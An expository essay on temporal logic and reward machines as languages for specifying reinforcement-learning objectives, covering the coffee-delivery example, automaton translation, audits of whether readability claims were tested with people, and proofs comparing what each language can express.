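# Temporal logic and reward machines as readable languages for stating task objectives

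## How an objective is written as a formula or as a state machine

Temporal logic and reward machines are two formal languages for stating what an artificial agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, should achieve. A temporal-logic formula specifies which events must happen, which must not, and in what order. A reward machine is a diagram of a task's stages connected by arrows, and the number on each arrow sets the agent's reward. Designers use these languages instead of writing a numerical reward function directly, which is the usual practice in reinforcement learning.

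A formal statement of this kind is called a specification, whether it sets conditions on behaviour or rules for rewarding it. Verification means checking that a system satisfies the specification, and validation means checking that the specification captures what people want. Advocates of temporal logic and reward machines hold that people can read, check and combine objectives written in these languages. This claim matters most for validation, because someone who misreads a specification cannot judge whether it captures what people want.

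### Rewards and memory

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and error. At each step it is in a state s, takes an action a and moves to a new state s′, with probabilities it does not know beforehand. A reward function r(s, a, s′) assigns a number to that transition. The agent chooses actions by a rule called its policy, and it tries to learn a policy that maximises the expected discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The discount factor γ is usually slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives after ten steps is worth about 0.35 now. The states, actions, transition probabilities, reward function and discount factor make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that earlier history makes no difference, so a Markov reward depends only on the latest transition.

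Many ordinary tasks do not fit that assumption. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that moves one square at a time through a small grid of rooms. It picks up coffee on a coffee square, delivers it on the office square, and breaks a decoration if it steps on one. The task is to deliver coffee to the office without breaking any decoration. Suppose the state records only the robot's position. The robot can step from the corridor into the office with or without coffee. State, action and next state are identical in the two cases, so a Markov reward must be the same in both, although it should be 1 with coffee and 0 without. *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024) calls such a pair a reward conflict.

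Adding memory to the state removes the conflict. If the state also holds one bit for "has fetched coffee", the two arrivals at the office become different states and can earn different rewards. Programmers can add such bits by hand, and deep-learning systems do something similar when they take the last few video frames as input instead of one. But Hyde and Santos point out that this usually makes the state overcomplicated or very sparse, so it is hard to work out what earns reward. Temporal logic and reward machines instead put the memory in a separate written object.

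### Propositions, labels and traces

A specification uses a set of atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about the current moment. The coffee task needs three: `coffee` (the robot is on a coffee square), `office` and `decoration`. The proposition `coffee` is true when the robot picks up the coffee and false one step later, even though the robot still has the cup. Because the proposition marks only the event, the formula or the machine has to keep track of what happened earlier.

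The labelling function takes a transition (s, a, s′) and returns the set of propositions that are true at that step. On a grid it can be a lookup table; on a physical robot it might be an image classifier. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons why reward functions are hard to write. One is the need for a labelling function, since the raw state may be only pixels, which are hard to write rules about. The other is the memory problem, where reward depends on earlier steps. In the paper's example, the agent must open the freezer door, take something out and close the door, and is rewarded only after doing all three. Both languages depend on correct labels. Toro Icarte and colleagues assume perfect detectors but concede that this is unrealistic in many real-world problems.

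A trace is a sequence of moments, each labeled with the propositions that are true at that moment. A run in which the robot wanders, fetches coffee, walks on and reaches the office gives the trace {} {coffee} {} {office}. Each pair of braces is one moment, and empty braces mean that none of the three propositions is true.

### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, adds four temporal operators to the ordinary connectives "not", "and", "or" and "implies". An LTL formula is true or false of a whole trace, which in the standard version never ends. The readings in the table follow the plain-English glossary that Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) compiled for a study of how people misunderstand LTL. The three dots stand for an endless series of empty moments.

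| Formula | Letter and symbol | Meaning | True of | False of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `next office` | X, ○ | `office` holds at the next moment | {} {office} {} … | {office} {} {} … |
| `eventually coffee` | F, ◇ | `coffee` holds at least once, now or later | {} {} {coffee} {} … | {} {} {} … |
| `always (not decoration)` | G, □ | `decoration` is false now and at every later moment | {} {coffee} {} … | {} {} {decoration} {} … |
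| `(not decoration) until office` | U | `office` holds at some moment, and `decoration` is false at every moment before it | {} {} {office} {decoration} {} … | {} {decoration} {office} {} … |

"Until" requires the robot to reach the office eventually, so a trace in which it never does makes the formula false, even if the robot breaks no decorations. The formula places no condition on what happens after the robot reaches the office, which is why the robot may break a decoration at the fourth moment of the trace in the "True of" column.

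*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) defines a formula as `true`, an atomic proposition, or something built from these with "and", "not", "next" and "until". The other operators are abbreviations. "Eventually φ" is short for "true until φ", and "always φ" is short for "not eventually not φ". "φ until ψ" is true at moment i if ψ is true at some moment k, equal to i or later, and φ is true at every moment from i up to but not including k.

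Operators nest, and nesting expresses order. The coffee task comes out as

`always (not decoration) and eventually (coffee and eventually office)`

In `eventually (coffee and eventually office)`, the inner "eventually" applies from the moment the robot gets the coffee, so the office visit has to come after it. A robot that visited the office first and fetched coffee later would still satisfy the unnested formula, `eventually coffee and eventually office`. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) matched patterns like this to standard test problems in reinforcement learning in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*. A taxi that must collect a passenger and then deliver them follows the same pattern as the coffee errand. Balancing a pole on a cart is `always (not dropped)`, swinging a pendulum up and holding it there is `eventually always upright`, and crossing a grid to a goal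 while avoiding a bad square is `(not bad) until goal`.

The words of an English instruction do not map one by one onto operators. For a game world with zombies at night, Camacho and colleagues translate "If it's night time, stay in the shed until daylight" as `always (night implies at shelter)`, which does not need an "until" operator.

### Traces that end, and traces of measurements

Robot runs and training episodes end, so their objectives can be written in finite-trace LTL (LTLf), which keeps the syntax of LTL but interprets it over traces that end. "Always" then means up to the last moment, and "next" is false at the last moment, whatever formula it applies to, because no next moment exists. Some formulas that differ on an endless trace become equivalent on a finite one. On an endless trace, `always eventually office` means that the robot keeps coming back to the office, while `eventually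 always office` means that it arrives and stays. On a finite trace, both mean that the robot is in the office at the final moment. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, therefore describe LTLf as less expressive than it might appear at first sight.

Signal temporal logic (STL) uses inequalities over measured quantities instead of yes-or-no propositions, and it attaches time intervals to its operators. In STL, a version of the office errand might be to stay more than 0.5 metres from every decoration throughout the first 60 seconds, and to come within 1 metre of the office at some time in that period.

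STL formulas can also score how strongly a trace satisfies them, and this score is called robustness. An inequality such as "distance greater than 0.5" scores the distance minus 0.5. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the lowest score in its interval, and "eventually" takes the highest. If the robot never comes closer than 0.7 metres to a decoration, the avoidance part scores 0.2. If its nearest approach to the office is 0.4 metres, the arrival part scores 0.6, and the whole formula scores 0.2, the smaller of the two. If the robot had passed a vase at 0.3 metres, the total would be −0.2, and a negative score means violation. A learning agent can use this score as feedback because it shows how close the agent came to satisfying the formula, which a bare "false" does not. However, taking the minimum is a meaningful comparison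 only if the quantities share a scale. If a formula mixes metres with degrees of tilt, someone has to decide how many degrees count as one metre.

### The reward machine

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that reads detected events and outputs the reward appropriate to the current stage of the task. Toro Icarte and colleagues define it as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩, in which the letters U and F have nothing to do with "until" and "eventually":

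- U is a finite set of machine states, one for each stage of the task that matters for reward.
- u₀ is the state in which the machine starts.
- F is a set of terminal states, at which the task is over. It may be empty, for tasks that never end.
- δᵤ is the transition function. It takes the current machine state and the set of propositions true at this step, and returns the next machine state.
- δᵣ supplies the reward. In a "simple" reward machine it returns a number for each combination of machine state and true propositions. In the general definition it assigns a whole Markov reward function r(s, a, s′) to each machine state.

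The general form is useful when reward depends on more than events. In one of the test tasks, a simulated running animal gets 1,000 points for each completed lap and loses a little at every step according to how hard it drives its joints, an amount that a list of yes-or-no events can't specify.

A reward machine for the coffee task needs only two non-terminal states. It starts in the state "no coffee yet" and stays there, giving reward 0, until the robot reaches a coffee square or a decoration. Reaching a decoration moves the machine to a terminal state with reward 0. Reaching coffee moves it to the state "carrying coffee", also with reward 0. From there, reaching a decoration ends the task with reward 0, and reaching the office ends it with reward 1.

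The reward machine runs alongside the agent. When the robot moves from s to s′, the labelling function returns the set of true propositions, the machine follows the matching arrow, and the robot receives the reward on that arrow. The policy chooses actions based on both the robot's position s and the machine's state u. The reward is Markov again over the pairs (s, u), because u records the part of the history that the reward depends on and s leaves out.

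### The same task in both languages

The table shows where the formula and the machine agree and disagree when run on traces, although both appear to express the same sentence. The last column shows the results for a repaired formula, which is given after the table.

| Trace | Formula with "always" | Reward machine | Formula with "until" |
|---|---|---|---|
| {} {coffee} {} {office} {} … | true | pays 1 at the fourth moment | true |
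| {} {coffee} {decoration} {office} {} … | false | ends at the third moment, pays nothing | false |
| {} {coffee} {} {office} {decoration} {} … | false | pays 1 at the fourth moment | true |

The original formula and the machine give the same result for the successful delivery and for the run with a breakage on the way. They differ when the robot delivers the coffee and then walks into a decoration, because "always" covers the whole trace, including everything after the delivery, whereas the machine has already issued the reward and stopped.

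The repair is to limit the ban on breakages to the errand itself:

`(not decoration) until (coffee and ((not decoration) until office))`

In words, the robot breaks nothing until it fetches coffee, and from that moment breaks nothing until it reaches the office. A designer could also keep "always", read the formula as LTLf, and end every trace at the moment of delivery, which would remove the disputed fifth moment. Deciding which behaviour is right is part of validation. People who work in the office may well want the vases safe after the coffee has arrived. If so, the formula with "always" was correct and the machine needs changing.

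Smaller differences hide in the arrows. In the machine's original version, by Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, the paying arrow carries the condition `office`. In the version of 2020 it carries `office and not decoration`. Both papers describe their machine in the same way, as one that pays if and only if the robot delivers coffee without breaking a decoration. On the grid the change makes no difference, because no square is both an office and a decoration. If two detectors could fire at once, the earlier machine would pay for a delivery that broke something on arrival. The formula that matches the later machine on every combination of labels is longer:

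`(not decoration) until (coffee and not decoration and next ((not decoration) until (office and not decoration)))`

The formula includes "next" because the machine needs two separate steps to read coffee and then office, while the shorter formula without "next" would also be satisfied if both occurred at the same moment.

### From formula to automaton

A formula is a condition on a whole trace, but an agent in the middle of a task needs to know how far it has got. Translating the formula into an automaton provides that. One way to do it by hand is to work out, after each moment, what the rest of the trace must still satisfy. For the shorter "until" formula the steps are these:

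- As long as the labels are empty, the formula that remains is the one at the start.
- After {coffee}, what remains is `(not decoration) until office`.
- After {office} at that stage, what remains is `true`: the trace satisfies the formula whatever comes next.
- After {decoration} at either unfinished stage, what remains is `false`, and nothing can rescue the run.

The four different remainders become the states of an automaton, and the labels that lead from one to another become its transitions. Giving the transition into `true` a reward of 1 and all the others a reward of 0 turns the automaton into a reward machine. When labels contain one event at a time, this is the same as the 2018 reward machine for the coffee task, which had four states and no terminal ones. After a delivery or a breakage, that machine stayed in the same state and gave a reward of 0.

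After {coffee} and {office}, the remainder of the formula with "always" is `always (not decoration)`, which never turns into `true`, however long the robot avoids decorations. On an endless trace, the robot could still violate it later, so a machine can never give a final reward for satisfying it. LTLf avoids this problem because its traces are finite. An LTLf formula translates into a deterministic finite automaton, which has a start state, a transition function and a set of accepting states. The automaton accepts a finite trace if it is in an accepting state when the trace ends, and the state with remainder `always (not decoration)` is accepting. Endless traces need automata with a different acceptance rule, typically that the run must pass through an accepting state infinitely often. Shao uses automata of this type, known as Büchi automata, and has the agent learn on the combination of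 environment and automaton, much as with a reward machine.

Camacho and colleagues gave a general method for the finite case. The designer writes a list of pairs, each a reward and a formula, and the agent receives the reward at every step where its history so far satisfies the formula. Software translates each formula into a finite automaton. The reward machine runs all the automata in parallel and, after each step, gives the sum of the rewards whose automata are in an accepting state. Camacho and colleagues prove that the machine gives the same rewards as the list. In the worst case, the automata become very large.

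Their version of the coffee task shows how the reward rule affects what the formula must include. Besides "always no decoration" and "eventually coffee, then office", their formula requires that once the robot has had coffee, it is in the office at the final moment and at no other. They explain that this clause keeps the robot from being rewarded a second time for being in the office. It also prevents other unwanted rewards, because the history of a robot that has delivered its coffee keeps satisfying the shorter formula. Without the clause, the robot would receive a reward of 1 at every later step, wherever it was, until it broke a decoration.

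### Declarative and procedural

Shao describes LTL as declarative, since a formula states what should happen, and reward machines as procedural, since a machine defines how the agent earns reward as events unfold. In the coffee example, the formula leaves implicit how to track progress, so a reader who wants to know what the robot should do after fetching coffee has to derive it, as in the steps above. The machine has a named state for that situation, with its arrows shown. However, the machine spreads the rule "never break a decoration" over one arrow from each working state, so a designer who adds a stage for collecting the mail has to remember to add the arrow again.

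The outputs differ too. An LTL formula is either true or false, so a learner's natural goal is to maximise the probability that it is true. A reward machine can attach any number to any arrow. Hyde and Santos note that ordinary automata only accept or reject, so a task with several sizes of reward needs several automata but only one reward machine. Take a robot that patrols rooms A, B, C and D forever. The formula is true whether the patrol is fast or slow. A machine with four states in a ring, which gives a reward of 1 each time the robot completes the circuit, gives the faster patrol a higher return. The two languages also differ in which objectives they can state, mainly for endless tasks.

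### Where the two languages came from

Temporal logic entered computing through program verification, when Amir Pnueli proposed it in *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977) as a way to reason about what a running program does over time. Robotics papers such as *LTL-Transfer* (2022) still cite him. Greenman and colleagues call LTL a long-time standard for writing specifications in computer-aided verification. Planning researchers took up the finite-trace form of LTL, which, according to *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces*, underlies the constraints on plans in version 3.0 of PDDL, the common language for planning problems. Roboticists adopted temporal logic for missions such as visiting some places in a set order while avoiding others, and robotics courses now teach LTL to students with no background in formal methods. One reason roboticists adopted it, according to *Neurosymbolic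 Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (2022), is that an agent can score highly on a reward function while doing something its designer never intended.

Using temporal logic to define rewards dates back at least to Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove in 1996. Their logic had operators that refer to the past, such as "since" and "yesterday", which suit a reward that depends on what has already happened. Two decades later, Littman and colleagues argued for LTL-style objectives in reinforcement learning. They compared a reward function to a program that takes an environment as input and produces a policy as output, and objected that this program needs rewriting whenever the environment changes. In their small example, an agent should maximise its chance of reaching a goal without touching a bad state. With a discount factor of 0.8 and a 30 per cent chance of slipping permanently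 into a bad state, no size of penalty for bad states makes the agent choose correctly, whereas the formula `(not bad) until goal` remains the right objective at any slip rate. They modified LTL because an agent cannot reliably learn from finite experience whether it will stay in a good state forever. In their variant, geometric LTL, every operator has a fixed chance of expiring at each step, so "always" means "for a random but finite time".

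Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018 for a different reason. They observed that learning algorithms treat the reward function as a black box, although a programmer wrote it and could show it to the algorithm. An agent that knows the errand has two stages can learn them faster. Reward machines were therefore meant mainly for the learning algorithm to read. Camacho and colleagues, a team that included the same researchers, later proposed reward machines as a common format into which software would translate specifications from whatever language a designer preferred. They acknowledged that the syntax of reward machines may not let programmers specify every kind of behaviour easily.

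## What is claimed about readability, and how often it was tested

Toro Icarte and colleagues designed reward machines for use by learning algorithms, and their experiments measure how fast agents learn. Many researchers who use formal specifications claim instead that people can read them and can therefore judge whether a robot has the right objective.

### The case for inspectability

The usual alternatives are hard to read. A neural network reward function consists of a great many numbers, few of which stand for anything a person could name. A handwritten reward function may spread the objective across a dozen bonuses and penalties.

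Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, give an example of what a formula offers instead. A robot must keep returning to two offices, stay out of the conference room whenever it is busy, and visit the break room at least once. With the operators in words, the objective is

`(always eventually office1) and (always eventually office2) and always (busy implies not conference) and eventually breakroom`

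Each operator in temporal logic has the same definition in every formula. In English, "wait until the taxi comes" leaves open whether a taxi ever has to come, but the "until" of temporal logic settles this. The whole objective also fits in a formula of a line or two.

A reader can also take the clauses one at a time. A trace that satisfies the whole formula satisfies every clause joined by "and", so someone who cares only about interrupted meetings can check the clause about the conference room and ignore the rest. This doesn't work for a reward function that adds up terms, because a large enough bonus for office visits can outweigh the penalty for walking in on a meeting.

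Finally, software can check a system against the formula, which it cannot do for an intention that exists only in the designer's head. A model checker explores every possible execution of a model of the system. It either confirms that all of them satisfy the formula or returns one that does not, which a person can then inspect.

Manganaris and colleagues write that formal methods could turn learned robot policies "from impressive but opaque models into transparent, reliable, and trustworthy solutions". They describe learned reward functions expressed as temporal-logic formulas or reward machines as "significantly more interpretable" than neural-network ones. In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2025), Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues credit formal languages with "ease of interpretability" and put interpretability first among the advantages of describing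 tasks as automata. Camacho and McIlraith make the claim in the title of their 2019 paper, *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic*.

Few of these writers define "interpretable". Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, infer that researchers call a specification interpretable when most of its numbers have a meaning attached and it is not too large, with no stated size limit.

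Some advocates concede that writing a specification takes skill. Watanabe and colleagues say that correct formal specifications also require "domain knowledge", and they have robots learn specifications from demonstrations partly because non-experts find complex ones too hard to provide. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes how specialists translated dangerous driving situations from an international standard into signal temporal logic. Although they had backgrounds in logic, they were helped by STL Debugger, a program that shows what a draft formula means so that its writer can check it against what they intended and revise it. These difficulties with writing don't contradict the claim that specifications are readable, since people can often read formulas they could not have written.

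### Four abilities under one word

"Readable" can refer to at least four abilities. The table sets them out for the coffee errand.

| Ability | With a formula | With a reward machine |
|---|---|---|
| Saying what it means | Put `eventually (coffee and eventually office)` into English | Describe the errand that the states and arrows define |
| Writing one from a description | Turn "deliver coffee without breaking anything" into a formula | Draw the states and arrows, and choose the rewards |
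| Judging a trace | Decide whether {} {office} {coffee} {} … satisfies the formula | Work out what reward the machine gives on that trace |
| Judging the outcome | Decide whether every run that satisfies the formula is acceptable | Decide whether the policy with the highest expected return is acceptable |

Judging whether a formula guarantees the wanted outcome is much harder than judging whether a single trace satisfies it. Let L(φ) be the set of runs open to the robot that satisfy the formula φ, and W the set of runs the person would accept. A patient reader can decide whether a trace t belongs to L(φ) by going through its moments in order. The formula guarantees the wanted outcome only if L(φ) lies entirely inside W, and it is useful only if L(φ) is not empty. No number of good examples establishes the guarantee, because a single run in L(φ) but outside W refutes it. A robot that can move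 in four directions has 4³⁰ possible sequences of thirty moves, about a billion billion, so the reader has to reason about the set as a whole.

Software could test whether L(φ) lies inside W if someone wrote W as a second formula, but that person would then have to validate the second formula. Tools that verify a system against its specification therefore do not remove the need for a human reader.

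Different experiments test different abilities, and a good score on one is weak evidence about another. Greenman and colleagues tested whether people could translate in both directions and judge traces. Siu and colleagues asked people to judge outcomes, and they were right 45 per cent of the time. Siu and colleagues also cite a study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer in which students learning Z, an older specification language, interpreted symbols correctly 89 per cent of the time but incomplete operations only 63 per cent.

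### Why a precise meaning may not reach the reader

The semantics of a temporal logic determine whether a formula is true for every trace, even if no reader can work out the answer. Similarly, the rules of chess are exact and fit on a few pages, but nobody can tell from them whether White can force a win.

Small marks can greatly affect a formula's meaning. Without its brackets, the conference-room clause becomes `always busy implies not conference`, which sounds the same when read aloud in English but means something different. By the usual convention, "always" now applies to `busy` alone, so the clause means that if the room is busy at every moment from now on, the robot is not in it now. If the room is free even once in a trace, the condition is false and the clause is true, so the robot could enter during every meeting without violating it.

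Familiar names can also mislead readers. Siu and colleagues recount experiments by Vinter, who found that computer scientists trained in Z did not always reason logically about specifications and fell back on habits from ordinary language, more often when the specifications referred to real things. A reader may well make the same mistake with the proposition `coffee` in the errand, taking it to mean "has coffee" instead of "picks up coffee now".

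A person can also translate every symbol correctly and still not understand what a formula describes. Siu and colleagues quote a signal-temporal-logic formula from a paper on inferring such formulas from data. It means that if z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491, then the speed v_y stays at or above 3.31 from 473 to 490; otherwise, y is below 10.54 at some time between 473 and 491. This translation is accurate, but it gives little idea of what motion the formula describes or whether anyone would want it. Siu and colleagues object that researchers usually produce such translations by hand when they write up their results. Someone who received only the formula would have to translate it alone.

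### An audit of temporal-logic papers

Siu and colleagues also counted how often researchers had checked the claim. They searched Web of Science, a database of scholarly publications, for work from 2012 to 2022 matching "temporal logic" together with "interpretable", "explainable" or "transparency". Of the 38 papers they found, they classed 25 as on topic because they claimed that people could interpret formal specifications, including papers where the specifications were meant to make an automated process easier to follow.

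The review took its scoring from Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, who in 2017 examined 23 papers from a workshop on explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to people. A paper earned one point if it cited social-science research showing that its way of improving interpretability suited human readers, and a second if it also built the cited method into its algorithm. Of the 25 papers in the review, three earned one point and the other 22 earned none. A separate point was available if people other than a paper's authors interpreted the specifications its method produced, and no paper earned it.

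The result is clear for those 25 papers but less clear for the field. If 11 per cent of papers in the field included a test, a random sample of 25 would still contain no tests about one time in twenty. These 25 were everything that one search string found in one database, not a random sample. The string leaves out "readable", "understandable" and "intuitive", and it would find a paper on reward machines only if the paper also mentioned temporal logic. Siu and colleagues do not report how many people scored each paper.

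The audit covers only papers that claim readability, so it leaves out studies that tested readers without making that claim. Siu and colleagues discuss several such studies separately, including ones by Vinter and by Greenman and colleagues, and note that all the participants had at least some training in formal methods. The audit therefore shows that a group of authors asserted readability without checking it, but not whether they were right, which is a question for the experiments.

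### Later counts

Searches turned up no later audit of temporal-logic papers. The closest is a short list in *STL* (2024), a follow-up experiment by Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, including Siu. *STL* lists six papers that claim to learn human-interpretable policies through formal methods. All six offer evidence that the learning works, but not that people can interpret the result. Two of them date from 2023 and 2024, after the period the audit covered.

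*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, reports a much larger count for explainable AI as a whole. The team worked with a librarian to collect 18,254 papers, of which only 253 had titles or abstracts with terms that suggested human evaluation. Three people scored each of the 253 and found that 128, or 0.7 per cent of all the papers collected, included some kind of human study. That figure is a minimum, because the search terms included phrases such as "user test" and "human evaluation" but not "user study".

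Smaller surveys that Suh and colleagues cite give higher rates. Nauta and colleagues found that one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences included an evaluation with users, and Wells and Bednarz found user testing in 8 of 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning. If one in five temporal-logic papers included a test with readers, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 25 would be less than 1 in 250. Even allowing for how Siu and colleagues gathered their papers, it still seems likely that temporal-logic researchers run tests with readers less often than other explainable AI researchers do.

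A human study may test none of the four abilities. Suh and colleagues report that many of the evaluations they read did little more than ask participants whether they thought the method was explainable, and 13 of the 128 papers did not give the number of participants. Similarly, ter Beek and Ferrari (2022) call empirical studies of formal methods and tools "rare", and some of those that exist collect opinions. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023) examined how automotive engineers at Bosch deal with inconsistent specifications. It mentions a survey of 216 people who were inclined to use formal methods if they had enough training and tool support, but their willingness does not show that they could read a notation correctly.

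### The evidence on reward machines

Two searches of a large preprint server found no study in which people read, wrote or checked reward machines. Such a study may exist elsewhere, but for now the claim that people find reward machines readable is supported only by argument.

A study of whether people can read these languages would not be hard to run. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) tested whether lay people understood the syntax and meaning of a language for asking questions about an agent's behaviour. Participants trained for about ten minutes and earned 15 cents for each correct answer, and the study took them about half an hour on average.

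Researchers would first need a common measure of understanding to compare reward machines with ordinary reward functions. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) reported that there was no comprehensive way to assess how well people understand rewards. Without one, calling a specification "more interpretable than a neural network" may mean only that it has fewer parts and that the parts have names.

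Results about formulas also don't automatically apply to reward machines. The named stages in a diagram may help readers, but readers also have to predict what an agent will do to maximise a discounted sum of rewards. Suppose a designer adds a reward of 0.2 for fetching coffee to the reward machine for the coffee task, to encourage the robot, and an arrow from "carrying coffee" back to "no coffee yet" for when it spills the cup. Delivery still earns 1 and ends the task. A robot that fetches and spills coffee every two steps collects 0.2 each time. At a discount factor of 0.99, this is worth about 10 in total, while fetching once and delivering is worth at most 1.2, so the best policy is to keep fetching and spilling coffee forever. A reader could explain every arrow correctly and still miss this, because it follows from the loop and the discount factor together.

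## Proofs about which objectives each language can express

People can check an objective in a formal language only if the language can express it. Researchers have proved many results about what linear temporal logic and reward machines can express, and these results depend on how they compare the languages. One method is to compare the rankings of policies that each language can produce. An older method, from formal language theory, is to compare the sets of traces that each language can pick out.

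### Comparing languages by their rankings

In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of specifying objectives, including Markov rewards, reward machines and LTL. They treat an objective as a ranking of all policies in a given environment, with ties allowed. Markov rewards and reward machines rank policies by expected discount return, and the designer chooses the discount factor as well as the rewards. An LTL formula ranks policies by their probability of satisfying it. One language can express another if, in every environment with finitely many states and actions, it can produce every ranking that the other can. To show that it can't, it is enough to find one ranking in one environment that only the other language can produce. For all 289 ordered pairs of the 17 languages, they determined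 whether the first can express the second.

A simpler test is whether a language can make the desired policy optimal, but Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that this test is too easy to pass. For any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some Markov reward makes that policy optimal. The designer could give a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes the policy's action and 0 otherwise, but writing that reward requires already knowing the right action in every state.

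Learning algorithms also often stop at a suboptimal policy, so a specification needs to rank the imperfect policies correctly too. Abel, Dabney and colleagues had proposed a different test in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2022), based on whether a language can separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones. Subramani and colleagues prefer rankings because a cut-off doesn't capture the order of the policies on either side of it.

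Rankings are a demanding standard because a language can fail by being unable to tie two bad policies that no designer would compare. For each result, it therefore matters whether the best policy changes too. The comparison also covers only policies that choose actions from the current state alone, whereas agents trained with reward machines normally also use the machine's state. Subramani and colleagues note that their impossibility results still hold when policies have memory, but some of the positive results do not. Their LTL formulas also use the environment's own transitions as atomic propositions, which leaves out the difficulty of defining vague everyday terms.

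Three small environments are enough to separate the three languages:

| Ranking | Markov reward | Reward machine | LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never leaving a safe state comes first, and all other policies tie | no | no | yes |
| Three deterministic policies in strict order, in a deterministic environment | yes | yes | no |
| Using different corridors out and back beats using the same one | no | yes | yes |

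### A small chance of leaving a safe state

In the first environment, an agent starts in a safe state and at each step either stays or leaves for good. If a policy leaves with probability e at each step, the chance that the agent is still safe after n steps is (1 − e)ⁿ. For any e above 0, this falls towards zero as n grows. At e = 0.001, it is about 37 per cent after 1,000 steps and less than 0.01 per cent after 10,000. On an endless trace, `always safe` therefore has probability 1 if e is 0 and probability 0 otherwise.

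Suppose the agent instead receives a reward of 1 for each step that it begins in the safe state, with a discount factor γ of 0.99. The expected return is the sum of γᵗ(1 − e)ᵗ over all steps t, which equals 1 / (1 − γ(1 − e)).

| Chance of leaving at each step, e | Probability of `always safe` | Expected discounted return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 99.0 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 91.0 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 50.3 |
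| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The formula ranks the policy that never leaves first and all the others equal. Subramani and colleagues prove that no reward machine can produce this ranking, whatever its rewards and discount factor. When e is very small, the agent almost certainly stays safe through the early steps, and discounting makes the later steps count for very little. At a discount factor of 0.99, all the steps after the first thousand together carry about 0.004 per cent of the total weight. As e shrinks towards 0, the return therefore approaches its value at e = 0. If every policy with e above 0 had the same return, the policy that never leaves would have that return too, and it could not come first. Markov rewards are a special case of reward machines, so the proof covers them as well.

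Discounting is the obstacle, since an undiscounted reward can produce the ranking. If the objective is the average reward per step over an endless run, the policy of never leaving scores 1 and every other policy scores 0. But events that happen only once don't affect a long-run average, so it cannot rank one route above another if both lead to the same final loop.

Designers probably would not often want the ranking that only LTL can produce here. The formula and the discounted reward have the same best policy. If the agent cannot avoid some risk, the formula gives it no reason to prefer e = 0.0001 to e = 0.1, although it would stay safe for about 10,000 steps on average with the first and 10 with the second. Geometric LTL, a variant by Littman and colleagues, removes the jump. If "always" has a 1 per cent chance of expiring at each step, the policy with e = 0.001 satisfies `always safe`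 with a probability of about 0.91.

### Three policies and two corridors

The second environment has one state and three actions, each of which leads back to that state. Policies A, B and C each repeat a different action forever. The environment and policies are deterministic, so each policy produces exactly one trace, and an LTL formula holds for that policy with probability 1 or 0. To rank A above B, the formula must be true for A and false for B. To rank B above C, it must be true for B, so no single formula can give both rankings. A Markov reward of 1, 0 and −1 for the three actions does.

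This limit affects ordinary objectives, such as preferring a fast delivery to a slow one and a slow one to none. Adding a deadline to a formula only changes which deliveries count as successes. When outcomes are random, a formula can rank many policies by their probability of satisfying it, but the ranking doesn't reflect how well a successful run went.

The third result separates Markov rewards from the other two languages. Subramani and colleagues adapted it from a proof by Abel and colleagues, using the example of a robot that shuttles between a kitchen and an office. The robot starts in either room with equal probability, and on each trip it takes the left or the right corridor. The designer wants it to go out by one corridor and return by the other, in either order.

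A Markov reward can depend only on the room the robot is leaving and the corridor it takes. Going out left and back right must earn more than going out left and back left, so returning right must earn more than returning left. But going out right and back left must also earn more than going out right and back right, which requires the opposite. A reward machine can store the last corridor and give a reward of 1 whenever the next one differs. In LTL, the objective is `always (left implies next right) and always (right implies next left)`.

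Reward machines are strictly more expressive than Markov rewards. A machine with a single state can reproduce any Markov reward, and machines with more states can produce rankings that no Markov reward can. LTL is neither more nor less expressive than either of them, because it can produce some rankings that they cannot, and each of them can produce some that LTL cannot.

### Every second step, and counting

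Formal-language theory studies which sets of traces a language can define, without considering rewards. LTL cannot express some conditions that are easy to state in English. One example is that a robot must report its position at every even step, counting from 0, and may report or stay silent at odd steps.

An obvious formula, `report and always (report implies next next report)`, rejects traces that the designer would accept. It requires reports at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, but if the robot makes an optional report at step 1, it also requires reports at steps 3, 5, 7 and so on.

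No other LTL formula works either, as Pierre Wolper showed in 1983. Consider traces in which the robot reports at every step except one. The trace is acceptable if the silent step is step 5 but not if it is step 4. A formula with three "next" operators has the same truth value on both traces. "Until", "always" and "eventually" can express that a silent step is coming but not how far away it is, and each "next" reaches only one step further ahead. In general, a formula with n "next" operators cannot distinguish silence at step n + 1 from silence at step n + 2. One of those steps is even and the other is odd, so every formula misclassifies one of the two traces.

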